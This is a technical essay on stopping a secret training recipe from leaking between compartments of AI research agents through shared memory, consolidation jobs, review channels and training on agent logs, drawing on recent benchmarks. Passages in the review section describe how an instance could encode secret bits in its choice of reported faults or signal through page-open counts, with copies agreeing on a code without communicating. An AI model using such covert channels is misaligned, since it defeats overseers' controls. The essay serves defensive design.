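For a system already in use, the arrows in the graph should come from logs. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested their own memory service, MemClaw, which records the author, time, scope and origin of each note. They rebuilt all 50 test chains, each four derivations long, with the right author at every step. They also found that the service let an agent fetch a note by its identifier without checking whether that agent was allowed to see it. A graph drawn from the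 written policy would have left out the arrow for this access. The operator fixed the problem during the study.

### How quickly the parts spread

Labels show that an instance could have met all four parts. Estimating how likely this is requires some assumptions about the notes. Suppose that 2% of the notes in a large common store state part A, 2% state part B, and likewise for C and D. An instance reads n notes picked at random and keeps what it learns. All n notes miss a given part with probability 0.98ⁿ, so the instance meets that part at least once with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It already knows its own part and needs the other three, which gives

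**probability of having the whole recipe = (1 − 0.98ⁿ)³**

| Notes read by each instance | Probability | Expected number out of 40 instances |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | fewer than 1 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 26 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 38 |

The formula assumes that draws are independent and that meeting one part does not change the chance of meeting another. The second assumption matters little if every note states at most one part, since the probability after 50 notes is then 0.25. It matters much more if the same 2% of notes state all four parts, because drawing one of them is enough and the probability after 50 notes is 0.64. A dreaming job that merges related tips would tend to produce such notes.

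Real agents also search a store for what they need. An instance in C whose training run keeps failing will look for notes on instability and may find part B within minutes, while one that only needs help with a file format may never see it.

Instances in the same compartment can also pool what they find. If all ten instances in compartment A read five notes each and copy useful tips into their shared memory store, the group makes 50 draws. It has a 26% chance of finding the other three parts, in which case all ten instances can read them. On average, about ten of the forty instances still get every part, but each reads only a tenth as many notes.

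Now suppose the laboratory trains the base model once on trajectories from all four compartments. The labels of the training data pass to the weights, so the new checkpoint carries {A, B, C, D}. From the next session, all forty instances carry all four labels, including any that have never opened the common store. Starting with a clean context no longer removes the labels, because every instance runs on the same labelled weights. To remove them, the laboratory would have to return to an earlier checkpoint or restrict who may use the new one.

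Separate adapters do not automatically avoid this. An adapter trained only on compartment A's trajectories carries {A} if the instances there have read only A's material. If they have also read the common store, their trajectories carry its labels too, and so does the adapter.

### What labels miss

A label shows what information could have flowed, but not how much. If an instance in A writes a tip about a faulty driver to the store, the store gets the same label, {A}, as it would if the instance had written the full data mixture. After each instance has read 50 notes, store-level labels would probably flag all forty instances, although by the calculation above only about ten would have the whole recipe.

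Labels that track only the movement of text can also miss leaks. Suppose an instance in B sends a standard request for more memory whenever the new architecture becomes unstable. The request never varies and contains nothing secret, but anyone who sees it learns about part B. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the confidentiality guarantee in Fides does not cover leaks of this kind, where secret data affect which step comes next. LLMbda is a small programming language for agents. Its labels also cover such choices, and the paper proves a form of noninterference for every program written in it.

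Refusing a request can also leak information. Landwehr describes Jonathan Millen's example of a system that obeys the Bell-LaPadula rules but passes on information through the error code for a denied request. Similarly, if an instance in C asks for a folder called "new-attention-tests" and gets "permission denied" instead of "no such folder", it learns that the folder exists.

### Measuring the amount

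The standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another is mutual information. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about a secret after seeing a message:

**I(message; secret) = uncertainty before the message − average uncertainty after it**

Suppose part C is one of 16 equally likely schedules. Identifying it takes four yes-or-no answers, or four bits. A note that narrows the choice to four schedules leaves two bits of uncertainty, so it has revealed two. Mutual information is the average number of bits a note reveals about the schedule, and it is zero only if the two are statistically independent. Because it is an average, it can be low even when there are rare but serious leaks. A system that discloses the full schedule in one note out of a hundred, and nothing in the rest, has a mutual information of only 0.04 bits per note.

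*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with labels that estimate such amounts. To control a whole project, a designer would also need to know how the amounts add up.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied this for agents in a line. Each agent has its own secret, receives a message from the agent before it and sends one to the agent after it. Suppose agent i's message reveals at most εᵢ about its own secret. The secrets are independent of one another, and agents learn about earlier secrets only through the messages. Asif and Amiri proved that, with four agents, the last message reveals at most

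**8ε₁ + 4ε₂ + 2ε₃ + ε₄**

about all the secrets together. If every agent has the same limit ε, the total is 15ε, and each extra agent roughly doubles it. They conclude that leakage grows exponentially along the chain and that the earliest agents matter most.

The bound is correct, but the doubling comes from the way they prove it. The same assumptions give a much lower one. Let Gᵢ be what agent i's message reveals about its own secret and all the earlier ones together. This splits into two amounts: what the message reveals about agent i's own secret, which is at most εᵢ, and what it reveals about the earlier secrets to somebody who already knows agent i's. Agent i learned about the earlier secrets only from the previous message, and processing a message cannot add information about them. The amount about the earlier secrets is therefore at most Gᵢ₋₁, so Gᵢ ≤ εᵢ + Gᵢ₋₁. For four agents, the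 total is at most

**ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + ε₄**

With equal limits, the bound is 4ε instead of 15ε. Leakage can at most add up along such a chain, and the bound gives no reason to guard the first agent more closely than the last.

The experimental results are still concerning. Asif and Amiri built chains of two to five small language models and estimated how much each agent's output revealed about its own secret, such as a private prompt. For a model with 7 billion weights answering medical questions, the average estimated leakage per agent rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. An attacker guessing the secrets from the outputs succeeded 58% of the time with two agents and 79% with five. The longer chains leaked more even though the fourth agent's job was to remove sensitive information and the fifth checked for compliance.

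Asif and Amiri present the rise as support for their theorem, but the theorem concerns what the last message reveals about all the secrets. They measured how much each agent leaked about its own, on average. The theorem takes those individual leaks as given, so it cannot explain why they grew.

They also trained the agents with a penalty for leakage. In the five-agent chain, this cut the average leakage estimate from 1.05 to 0.14 and the attacker's success rate to 30%, while correct answers to harmless questions fell from 87% to 81%. The estimates come from a small neural network that looks for a statistical link between output and secret. A low estimate shows only that this network found little evidence of a link, and the agents had been trained to lower that same estimate.

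In a common memory store, unlike in a chain, an instance can read many notes about the same secret. If their writers worked independently, fifty notes that each reveal a tenth of a bit about part B could together reveal up to five bits. Notes that depend on one another can reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone. For example, one note might contain the optimiser schedule scrambled with a random key, and another the key. Either note alone reveals nothing about the schedule, but an instance that reads both can recover all of it. A limit on leakage therefore has to cover everything an instance has read, in every session whose notes it can still use.

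## Dividing a common memory

A limit on what an instance may learn is easiest to enforce if notes from other compartments never reach it. In the four-part example, most of those notes would arrive through the common store for engineering tips. The laboratory could split that store, filter it, or tell the agents not to share secrets. Recent experiments give some idea of how well each option works and how much information leaks from a shared memory when nobody is trying to steal it.

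### Leaks without an attacker

Bhattarai and Vu's shared playbook is an invented example, but the mechanism is realistic. The methods and parameters the agent saves for the crystallographer can reveal research directions the crystallographer hasn't published. A colleague can learn of them just by asking what the group has been doing, even when everyone behaves reasonably.

In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often one user's harmless notes affect another user. They used two agents, both running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records and saves each question with its solution to reuse the code. The other works in a simulated Slack workspace and keeps every user's conversation in its context. They wrote 34 conventions that a user might sensibly ask for, such as taking "last year" to mean the past twelve months.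 A second user then asked a related question to which the convention did not apply. The researchers ran that question with and without the first user's conversation in the shared memory and counted how often the result changed.

This is close to the test for noninterference, and the agents failed it. The result changed in 60% and 71% of runs on two hospital databases, and in 57% of runs in Slack. In one case, a user accepted the agent's explanation that the general channel was for official announcements. When another user later asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, it chose a smaller one.

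The rates are high partly because Yang and colleagues deliberately chose conventions that clash with the later questions. They also counted changed results rather than disclosed secrets. A count of errors would miss the leak that worries the laboratory most, in which a note about part B reaches compartment C and improves its work without causing a wrong answer. The errors were also hard to spot, and on one of the hospital databases 98% of the failures were wrong answers that looked like normal ones.

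*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) measures disclosure directly, using a benchmark of 265 workplace scenarios. In each scenario, several users share a system of agents to reach a decision, such as whether a hospital should discharge a patient. Each fact has two labels, one for whether the decision needs it and one for which users may know it. Someone planning a meeting needs to know that a colleague is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the colleague is seeing a doctor. Every task has a solution that reveals nothing private, and all the users cooperate.

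In one set of tests, each user had an agent with its own data, no agent had a lasting memory, and all of them had strong instructions to protect privacy. The agents still passed between 10% and 34% of the hidden facts to somebody who should not have had them, depending on the model and on whether a coordinator relayed the messages. (Gupta and colleagues counted a fact as leaked if it slipped out in any of three runs.)

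They then gave each agent a private store and access to a shared one. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents found 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed. They also sent one another fewer messages, and those messages contained less inappropriate material. But the share of hidden facts that reached the wrong user rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. The leaks had moved from the messages into the memory, so someone who audited only the messages would have reported an improvement.

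In the benchmark, when a single agent handled everything, it mostly leaked information that seemed related to the task. It disclosed 36% of the private details attached to a fact it needed and 43% of the facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision, but only 0.2% of the personal facts that had nothing to do with the task. This is a problem for a research partition, because a note on part B looks relevant to an agent in compartment C that is trying to explain a failed training run.

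### Access and forgetting pull against usefulness

*GATEMEM* (2026) adds deletion to the test. The benchmark consists of 91 long, invented histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, with about 13 people in each. At 2,218 checkpoints, somebody asks the system a question. In 728 of them the person is entitled to an answer, and in 727 the system should withhold all or part of it. The other 763 ask about something that a user has told the system to forget. If U is the share of entitled questions that the system answers correctly, A the share of access violations and F the share of forgetting failures, then

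**score = U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)**

A system does badly on this score if it answers everybody or refuses everybody. The results below are for GPT-5.4. "Whole history" means the model has every past turn in its context. Plain retrieval searches the past turns for relevant ones, and policy-aware retrieval also takes account of who is asking and what the rules allow.

| Setting | Method | Correct answers (U) | Access violations (A) | Forgetting failures (F) | Score |
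|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Whole history | 91% | 10% | 2% | 80 |
| Hospital | Plain retrieval | 65% | 25% | 8% | 45 |
| Hospital | Policy-aware retrieval | 37% | 11% | 4% | 32 |
| Office | Whole history | 90% | 34% | 5% | 57 |
| Office | Plain retrieval | 74% | 30% | 10% | 47 |
| Office | Policy-aware retrieval | 76% | 20% | 6% | 57 |

Compared with plain retrieval, policy-aware retrieval more than halved the access violations in the hospital histories, but it also lost a large share of the correct answers. In the offices it reduced violations without losing correct answers. No method, including three dedicated memory systems, did well on all three measures in every setting.

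Forgetting varied even more. With GPT-5.4, the failure rate ranged from 2% to 37% across methods and settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, failed on 65% of the deletion questions in the offices when it had the whole history. Indirect questions caused many of the failures. An agent that will not repeat a deleted instruction may still say yes when asked whether the instruction was to call a particular manager. In an access test, a relative asked which of two medical charts a patient had. Two memory systems gave supposedly redacted answers that named different charts.

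The failure rates may overstate how much leaked, because the benchmark also counts a reply as a failure if it reveals nothing but is of the wrong type, such as a refusal where the expected answer is that the system has no such memory. The benchmark's task is also harder than the laboratory's in one respect, because its permissions change during a conversation. A laboratory instance in compartment C stays there, and code can look up which compartment it is in.

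### Four ways to keep notes apart

The laboratory can choose between four methods, listed from strictest to loosest: separate stores, one store with ownership filters, labels that a model infers, and an instruction to withhold. With separate stores or ownership filters, ordinary code checks an identity against a list, so the note's content does not affect the outcome. With inferred labels or an instruction to withhold, a language model has to read the note and judge whether it is secret. The model will sometimes judge wrongly, and a cleverly worded request can make that more likely.

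**Separate stores.** Each compartment gets its own store, which the platform attaches only to that compartment's sessions. An instance in C cannot open a folder that does not exist on its machine, however it phrases the request. The weak point is the script that opens sessions, since one wrong line can attach store A to a session in C. The laboratory should keep a fixed table of permitted compartment and store combinations, and have the launching software refuse any other. Separate stores do not prevent leaks by other routes. Gupta and colleagues' agents leaked information through messages even though they had no shared memory.

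**Ownership filters.** All notes go into one store, each labelled with its owner, and every read passes through a filter. This avoids duplication and makes it easy to search everything a reader is allowed to see, but every route into the store has to apply the same filter. Margalit and colleagues found that direct fetches in MemClaw, their memory service, were unprotected because the code identified the calling agent and then ignored the result. After the fix, all 36 forbidden fetches in a new test failed, and the service replied that the note did not exist.

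The results for search are less reassuring. In one test, agents searched with a key valid for the whole customer account and filtered for notes from their own group. Of 164 searches that should have found nothing, 72 returned a note from another group. In a second test, none of 80 such searches did. The two results are hard to reconcile. A laboratory with only four compartments has little reason to rely on such a filter, since four separate stores cost almost nothing, though this might change with hundreds of compartments.

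A single store can also leak information through its check for duplicates. MemClaw rejects a new note if it closely resembles an existing one. If a store makes that comparison across compartments, an instance in C can save a guess about part B and learn from the rejection that somebody has already written it down. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system that avoids this by comparing a private note only with the same user's other private notes.

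**Inferred labels.** In Microsoft's AIM, a model marks each new note public or private. The search index then enforces the labels in code by excluding other users' private notes from every search, but this protects only the notes that the model has labelled correctly. Johnson and colleagues tested five models on 672 interactions from 93 invented users, and the models chose the right label between 89.5% and 96.0% of the time.

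If each of the forty instances saves five notes a day, even the best model would mislabel about eight of the 200. If half of those mistakes made a secret note public, four secret notes would become visible to everybody every day. AIM's criteria would also suit a laboratory poorly. Under its instructions, personal preferences and health data are private and shared resources are public, so an optimiser schedule that ten instances use could easily be labelled public.

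A partitioned laboratory already knows which compartment each session belongs to, so it can label every note with that compartment by default and does not need a model to guess. A model might then suggest which notes are harmless enough to share, as long as it does not make the final decision.

**An instruction to withhold.** Here the agent has all the notes and an instruction not to reveal some of them. *MemLeak* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a similar case, using 113 invented user profiles with 20 facts each and asking agents to forget half of them. When the facts stayed in the agent's context and it only had an instruction to forget them, 17.0% of 1,053 questions elicited a supposedly forgotten fact. When the system deleted the text, fewer than 1% did. The experiment concerns one user's own data rather than a boundary between users, but in both cases the model must avoid revealing information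 that is in its context.

The 17% rate is for a single question. If each new question had an independent 17% chance of extracting the fact, at least one of ten would succeed about 84% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and some facts may be impossible to extract with any number of questions, but an insider with months to keep asking is well placed to find the facts that can be extracted.

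A model can sometimes infer a deleted note from what remains in memory. Wang and Zhang found that a model could reconstruct 18.3% of the deleted facts from related text that the system had kept, and 12.0% from images filed under other facts. One deleted fact was that a user liked to dive in warm tropical waters, and the model inferred it from pictures that included a dive watch and a coral reef. Nearly half of the facts that leaked through images could not be recovered from the remaining text, so a reviewer who read only the text would have missed these leaks.

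### What consolidation does to a note

Separate stores fail immediately if a consolidation job reads all of them and writes one common memory. Ownership filters also fail, but less visibly. Suppose these two notes are pending when the weekend's dreaming job begins.

- From compartment A: "Runs on the new mixture diverge early unless code is below a fifth of the data."
- From compartment C: "Small early steps seemed to stop the divergence, but that was one run."

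The dreaming job might turn them into a single line: "To prevent early divergence, keep code below a fifth of the data and start with small steps." This line combines pieces of parts A and C without showing who wrote what, and a filter that looks for the owner finds only the dreaming job. It also omits the doubt about the single run and turns an observation from one compartment into advice for all forty instances.

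*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents alter information when they save it, even from a single conversation. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user makes a claim in one chat, and the agent in a second chat can learn of it only through a note that the agent chose to write. Across sixteen models, 38.8% of runs produced a note that stated the claim with more authority than the user had given it. Some saved claims also influenced answers in a different subject area.

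Answers in the second chat relied on the claim 68.1% of the time if the agent had saved it and 35.6% if it had not. Part of that gap may arise because agents save claims they already find convincing, so the remedies are more informative. Editing the stored note reduced failures only from 36.3% to 30.3% in one of the two agent systems, while a strong instruction not to save such claims brought failures down to the level of runs that had saved nothing.

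Yang and colleagues tried to prevent contamination with a rewriting step. Before the agent saved an interaction, a model removed conventions specific to one user and kept the parts that others could reuse. If it could not separate them, it saved nothing. In Slack, where the memory was plain conversation, this cut contamination from 57% to 6%. On the hospital databases, contamination fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%.

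The difference came from the saved code. If a user had asked for rounded costs, the rewriter deleted the request but left the rounding function in the stored solution, and the agent copied that function for the next user. Conventions about the order of the work were the hardest to remove because they shaped the whole program rather than appearing in any single line. On one database, contamination from these conventions fell only from 44% to 41%.

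A partitioned laboratory has the same problem with the training scripts in its skill library. Cleaning a script's description could even make the leak harder to find, because it would remove the words that explained the code but leave the secret default values in place. The safest course is to write shared code from scratch, using a reviewed description, in a session that has never had access to the original.

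These experiments show that nobody can tell from the wording of a rewritten note where its content came from. None of them merged notes from several compartments, so they do not measure the leak rate of a job like dreaming.

### The label of a summary

Since the text is no guide, a summary needs the same high-water mark as any other new file:

**label of a summary = union of the labels of everything the job read**

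This includes notes that seem to have had no effect, because a note can also influence what the model leaves out. Software must store the label in a separate field that the model cannot rewrite.

The rule is sound but expensive. Suppose a job summarises k notes picked at random, with each of the four compartments equally likely to have written any of them. A compartment may read the summary only if it wrote all k notes, so the chance that any compartment may read it is

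**4 × (1/4)ᵏ**

General notes with an empty label help for a while. If four out of five notes are general, a given note is fit for compartment A with probability 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85. Summaries made entirely of general notes are fit for all four compartments, and the formula must not count them four times:

**4 × 0.85ᵏ − 3 × 0.8ᵏ**

| Notes in the summary | Chance that some compartment may read it: no general notes | Chance with four in five notes general |
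|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 47% |
| 20 | practically zero | 12% |
| 50 | practically zero | 0.1% |

A dreaming job can cover a hundred sessions. If those sessions came from all four compartments, none of the forty instances could read the result. The next job would start from that store and inherit its label, so mixing compartments in one weekend's job would make every later version unreadable too.

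The model read all the sources of such a summary in one context, so any of them may have shaped any line. If the laboratory has the model cite sources for each line and labels the lines accordingly, it is relying on another judgement by the model. It works better to sort the notes by label first and run a separate job on each group. The summary of A's notes then carries {A}, and everybody in compartment A may read it. However, no job sees notes from B and C together, so the laboratory gives up the discoveries that only such a job could make.

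### A general store that flows one way

These rules still prevent the forty instances from sharing some useful findings. An instance in A that finds a faulty graphics driver cannot warn the others, so three more compartments will waste an afternoon on the same fault. A general store solves this if information flows through it in only one direction. All forty instances mount it read-only, and nothing goes in without review. Its label is empty, so reading it never raises an instance's own label.

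The safest contributors to the common memory are those who know none of the secrets. The laboratory could run a few support instances on the same machines with public models and public data. These instances would encounter many of the same driver faults and full disks, and could write about them freely because they have read no labeled material. Engineers without clearance for any part could also contribute.

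Some useful tips will come only from the compartments, and those need a reviewer with permission to remove a label. Choosing that reviewer is difficult, because somebody cleared for all four parts would recognise any of them in a tip but would also hold the whole recipe, while somebody with no clearance could approve a tip without noticing that it gives away part A.

The best compromise is one reviewer for each compartment, cleared only for that compartment. The reviewer for A sees only proposals from A and knows what to look for. But a tip from A and a tip from C may each be harmless alone and reveal something together, and neither reviewer sees both before publication. An instance that holds none of the secret parts can help by periodically reading the whole general store and trying to work out the recipe from it.

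A model could do the first round of review. Gupta and colleagues tried two tools that check or clean the information an agent has gathered. With either tool, the agent disclosed about 6% of the inappropriate facts, compared with 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol on its own. But it kept only 75 to 78% of the facts it needed, down from 97%. Losing a quarter of the tips about drivers would hardly matter, but letting 6% of the secrets through would, so a person should still read whatever the model approves.

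Reviewers' work will be easier if they accept only short forms with fixed choices. An instance can hide a message in the wording of free text, and images are worse, given how much Wang and Zhang's model inferred from them. A form might offer 50 programs, 20 kinds of fault and 10 remedies. That makes 10,000 possible tips, so each can carry at most about 13 bits, which is still enough for a leak. If part C is one of 16 schedules, as in the earlier calculation, four bits identify it, and a determined instance could encode them in its choice of which true fault to report. An instance in another compartment would have to know the code, but all forty run on the same weights, so two copies might settle on the same code without communicating.

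Releasing tips in batches, with a cap on the number from each compartment, reduces both the amount shared and what can be inferred from the timing. The reviewer's reasons for rejecting a tip should go back only to the compartment that proposed it.

Reading must also leave no trace that other compartments can see. Many document systems list the most popular pages or rank search results by how often people open them. If the general store did this, an instance in A could signal C by opening the same tip a hundred times. The store would then be a shared place to write, even though every session mounts it read-only.

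### Stores and jobs for the four-part recipe

With these rules, the laboratory can rebuild its memory as follows.

| Store | Label | Who writes | Who reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four working stores, one per compartment | {A}, {B}, {C} or {D} | The compartment's ten instances and its own dreaming job | The same instances and job |
| Four proposal stores, one per compartment | {A}, {B}, {C} or {D} | The compartment's ten instances | The reviewer for that compartment |
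| General store | Empty | Support instances, uncleared engineers and the four reviewers | All forty instances, read-only, and the support instances |
| Old common store for engineering tips | {A, B, C, D} | Nobody | Nobody |

A session in compartment A mounts its working store and proposal store with write access, and the general store as read-only. The launching software takes this list from a fixed table and does not mount any other store.

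The single weekend dreaming job becomes four, each reading one working store and one compartment's sessions. A fifth may tidy the general store, using only that store and the support instances' sessions. Only engineers cleared for a compartment should be able to open the transcript of its job. The laboratory must also turn off automatic updates that draw on sessions from more than one compartment.

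The skill library needs the same division. Scripts that a compartment writes stay in its working store, and a script for general use has to go through a reviewer or come from a support instance.

The laboratory should delete the old common store, even though most of its contents are probably harmless. Nobody can now tell which lines came from which part, and if a model were asked to pick out the safe ones, the laboratory would again be relying on the model's judgement. The support instances can rediscover any tips worth keeping.

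Under the new arrangement, none of the 600 pairs of instances from different compartments shares a memory store that either instance can write to. A tip about a driver can still pass from A to C, but only through the reviewer for A, and the laboratory knows where somebody removed the label.

The troubleshooting instances, which may see two parts in a session, don't fit into the table. Their notes carry two labels, so no session in the four compartments may read them. Four parts make six pairs, so covering every pair would require six more stores, each open only to sessions on that pair. Until there is a clear need for these stores, it is simpler to give troubleshooting instances no lasting memory and have an engineer cleared for both parts write down what the instances found.

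## How much of an agent's work training leaves in the weights

The rebuilt stores keep the four compartments' notes apart, but logging software still saves every session to one training archive. How much a model learns about the recipe from that archive depends on which parts of each session the training uses and how it uses them.

### One trajectory from compartment A

Suppose an instance in compartment A spends a day finding out why small models diverge on a new data mixture. Its trajectory mentions the mixture almost everywhere, but only some of the tokens are targets, which training makes more or less likely. The rest are only context for the targets that follow.

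| Piece of the trajectory | Example | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and stored notes | "Keep code below a fifth of the data" | Context |
| The agent's reasoning | "The loss jumped when code reached 22%" | Target |
| Tool calls | A configuration file with the new proportions | Target |
| Tool results | The loss at every hundredth step | Context |
| Final report | A recommended mixture, with reasons | Target |

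This division gives little protection, because an agent constantly repeats in its reasoning what it has just read in a file. If the laboratory includes raw transcripts in a model's main training, as it would web pages, every token becomes a training target.

### Three ways to train on it

**Supervised fine-tuning** makes the model imitate a saved text. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave each target token and adjusts the weights to raise it:

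**loss = average of −log p(token, given everything before it)**

Suppose the final report recommends 18% code. If the model assigned "18" a probability of 1%, the loss on that token is 6.6 bits, and training on it has a large effect on the weights. If the number was already in the context, the model might assign it 99%, and the loss would be about 0.01 bits. The model therefore learns most from tokens it could not easily predict from the context, which in a research log include the new findings.

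**Reinforcement learning with a final reward** lets the model attempt a task several times and scores each attempt at the end. One attempt moves the weights by an amount proportional to

**(reward − average reward) × sum of the gradients of log p(token)**

The gradients are the directions that would make each token of the attempt more likely, just as in supervised fine-tuning. The reward only determines whether training makes the whole attempt more or less likely, and how strongly. GRPO, a common version, also divides by the spread of the rewards, so a rare success counts for more. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, it gets a weight of 3.9, whereas if eight succeed, each gets a weight of 1.

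**On-policy distillation** has a student model write the text and a teacher model grade every token. In the version in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, the loss for a token is

**log p(student) − log p(teacher)**

averaged over what the student writes, so the student drifts away from tokens that the teacher finds unlikely. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use the method. It is cheap. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from the Qwen team, who raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, and to 74.4% with 1,800 hours of on-policy distillation.

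The teacher can be a copy of the student with something extra in its context. If the laboratory gave the teacher part A's files and the student only the task, the training would move the influence of those files into the student's weights. The method is meant to do this, but here it would work against the partition. However, the teacher can grade only what the student writes, so a student that never writes an unusual schedule may never learn it this way. Supervised fine-tuning can teach the student words that it would not have produced.

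### Room for the recipe

Written out, the whole recipe might take 2,000 characters. At about two bits per character, that is 4,000 bits, which would fit in 4,000 weights even if each weight could store only one bit. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that the smallest possible LoRA adapter for a Llama model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million weights, so the recipe would fill about 0.13% of the adapter.

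So a model has plenty of room, although it cannot keep everything it reads. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had roughly three bits of capacity for each token of its training data. A token of ordinary English is about four characters long and carries perhaps eight bits of information, so GPT-4 could not have stored most of the wording.

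Repetition has a large effect on what a model retains. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao et al., 2025) surveys experiments in which models seldom memorised rare passages, while memorisation rose more than proportionally with the number of copies. Larger models memorised more, and text from late in training survived better than text from the beginning. These findings are bad news for the laboratory. If ten instances in compartment A each run one session a day for 125 working days, the archive will hold 1,250 trajectories about the data mixture. Deduplication software would catch few of them, because each describes the mixture in different words. The laboratory would probably also train on them late, after the model has learned general language.

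### One bit per episode

There is a serious argument that reinforcement learning should retain very little of an agent's work. An episode, one attempt from start to reward, may contain thousands of tokens. Supervised fine-tuning gets a signal from each of them, while a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit for the whole episode, and an average of 0.08 bits if the agent succeeds once in a hundred attempts. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the method's success as puzzling for this reason, since a single episode can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

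In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, a model trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that gave it about 320,000 bits to absorb. An adapter with 3 million weights should hold that easily, and training the adapter worked as well as training all the model's weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million episodes, so by the same count it absorbed at most 5.3 million bits. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes a method for compressing what a model gains from reinforcement learning into a few kilobytes.

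Even on these numbers, the laboratory should remain cautious. The mathematics run had room for 80 copies of the recipe, and a few kilobytes would hold several. However, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems does not favour storing an optimiser schedule.

The argument has a bigger weakness when it comes to research agents. It counts only the information that enters through the reward. In the mathematics experiment, that is fair, because the problems are public and the model writes everything else itself. An agent in compartment A also has secret files and experimental results in its context, and it writes about them. The correct limit for one episode, with a pass-or-fail reward, is

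**what the update can reveal about the secret ≤ what the episode's text reveals about it + 1 bit**

Here the text includes the context. For a public mathematics problem, the text reveals nothing about the recipe, so the limit is one bit. For the agent in part A, the text may contain everything in part A, so the limit is all of that plus one bit, which gives no protection. For example, if the agent writes "18% code" on the way to a successful run, the reward adds only the one bit that reinforces this text, and the 18% figure comes from the text itself.

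The weights may keep much less than a high limit allows. The agent may have copied "18%" from its context, in which case training on it changes the weights only slightly. The update also makes "18%" more likely in that particular context, and an instance in compartment C will have a different one. Experiments are needed to measure how much carries over.

### What reinforcement learning leaves behind

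Some models can reproduce questions they were trained on. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open model with 7 billion weights that was trained to reason through reinforcement learning. They gave it only the opening of its standard prompt format and collected 100,000 continuations. The model consistently produced a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. Several of the questions were exact copies from the training set, including a polynomial division problem.

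They also measured, before and after reinforcement learning, how likely the model was to write each training question. Many questions became more likely, and for some the probability rose from about one in 100 billion to one in 100,000. This is odd because the questions are context, and the method does not try to make them more likely. Barbero and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but the model may learn the questions through its reasoning. In the polynomial example, it begins by restating the problem, and the restatement is part of the output it is trained on.

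This result bears most directly on part D of the four-part recipe, the practice tasks. In a further experiment, Barbero and colleagues extracted questions from a model trained by reinforcement learning, filtered them, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on 57,000 of them. The copy scored about as well on four mathematics benchmarks as the model that had practised on the original questions. Someone with the weights may therefore be able to make a usable substitute for part D without seeing the task files.

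The attack requires control over the prompt format, which customers of a closed model normally lack but employees and research agents inside a laboratory may well have. Barbero and colleagues do not report what share of the reinforcement-learning questions the model recited. The questions were also school-style mathematics, which is easier to reproduce than an unfamiliar method because the base model has read so much of it.

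Earlier evidence points the other way. Xiong and colleagues report that in a 2024 experiment by Pappu and colleagues, models that write code usually retained text memorised in fine-tuning through later reinforcement learning from human feedback, but there was minimal evidence that they memorised the reinforcement learning data itself. The results may differ partly because Pappu and colleagues looked for close matches in wording. When Barbero and colleagues extracted fine-tuning data from another open model, OLMo 2, they estimated that matching by wording missed at least nine-tenths of what matching by meaning found. The type of reward also differed. Neither result rules out the other, so a laboratory that wants to keep a secret should plan for the possibility that its model memorises reinforcement learning data.

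What a model retains of its own writing matters more for research agents, because they do more than answer fixed questions. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested this retention with false statements, which a model is unlikely to have learned anywhere else. They trained six open models with GRPO on 3,609 questions, either about a set of articles and stories or about general knowledge. They then picked out false claims that the models had made in attempts that ended in a correct answer. They turned each claim into a multiple-choice question and put it to checkpoints from before and after the update.

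After the update, the models chose their own false claims more often, by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false claims from questions outside the training. The reward depended only on the final answer, but training also strengthened the false claims because they were in the text used for training.

When models stated something false and then corrected themselves, they retained the false claim about as strongly as claims they had not corrected, with a gap of at most 0.18 points for any model. If an agent writes "the mixture is 18% code, but I should leave that out of the report", the report would omit the number, but training on the trajectory would still teach it. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this is because GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes. In research, a rare success is often the episode that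 contains the discovery.

The effect lasted through a second round of training. A common safeguard, which penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, reduced the effect by only 0.52 points.

These numbers are still small. Recognising a claim among four options is far easier than writing it unprompted, although the models also became more likely to produce the claims as free text. The model had also generated every claim itself, so each was already plausible to it. A secret that runs against common practice might be harder to absorb. However, these claims came from single attempts, and a research archive would repeat the same finding in hundreds of sessions.

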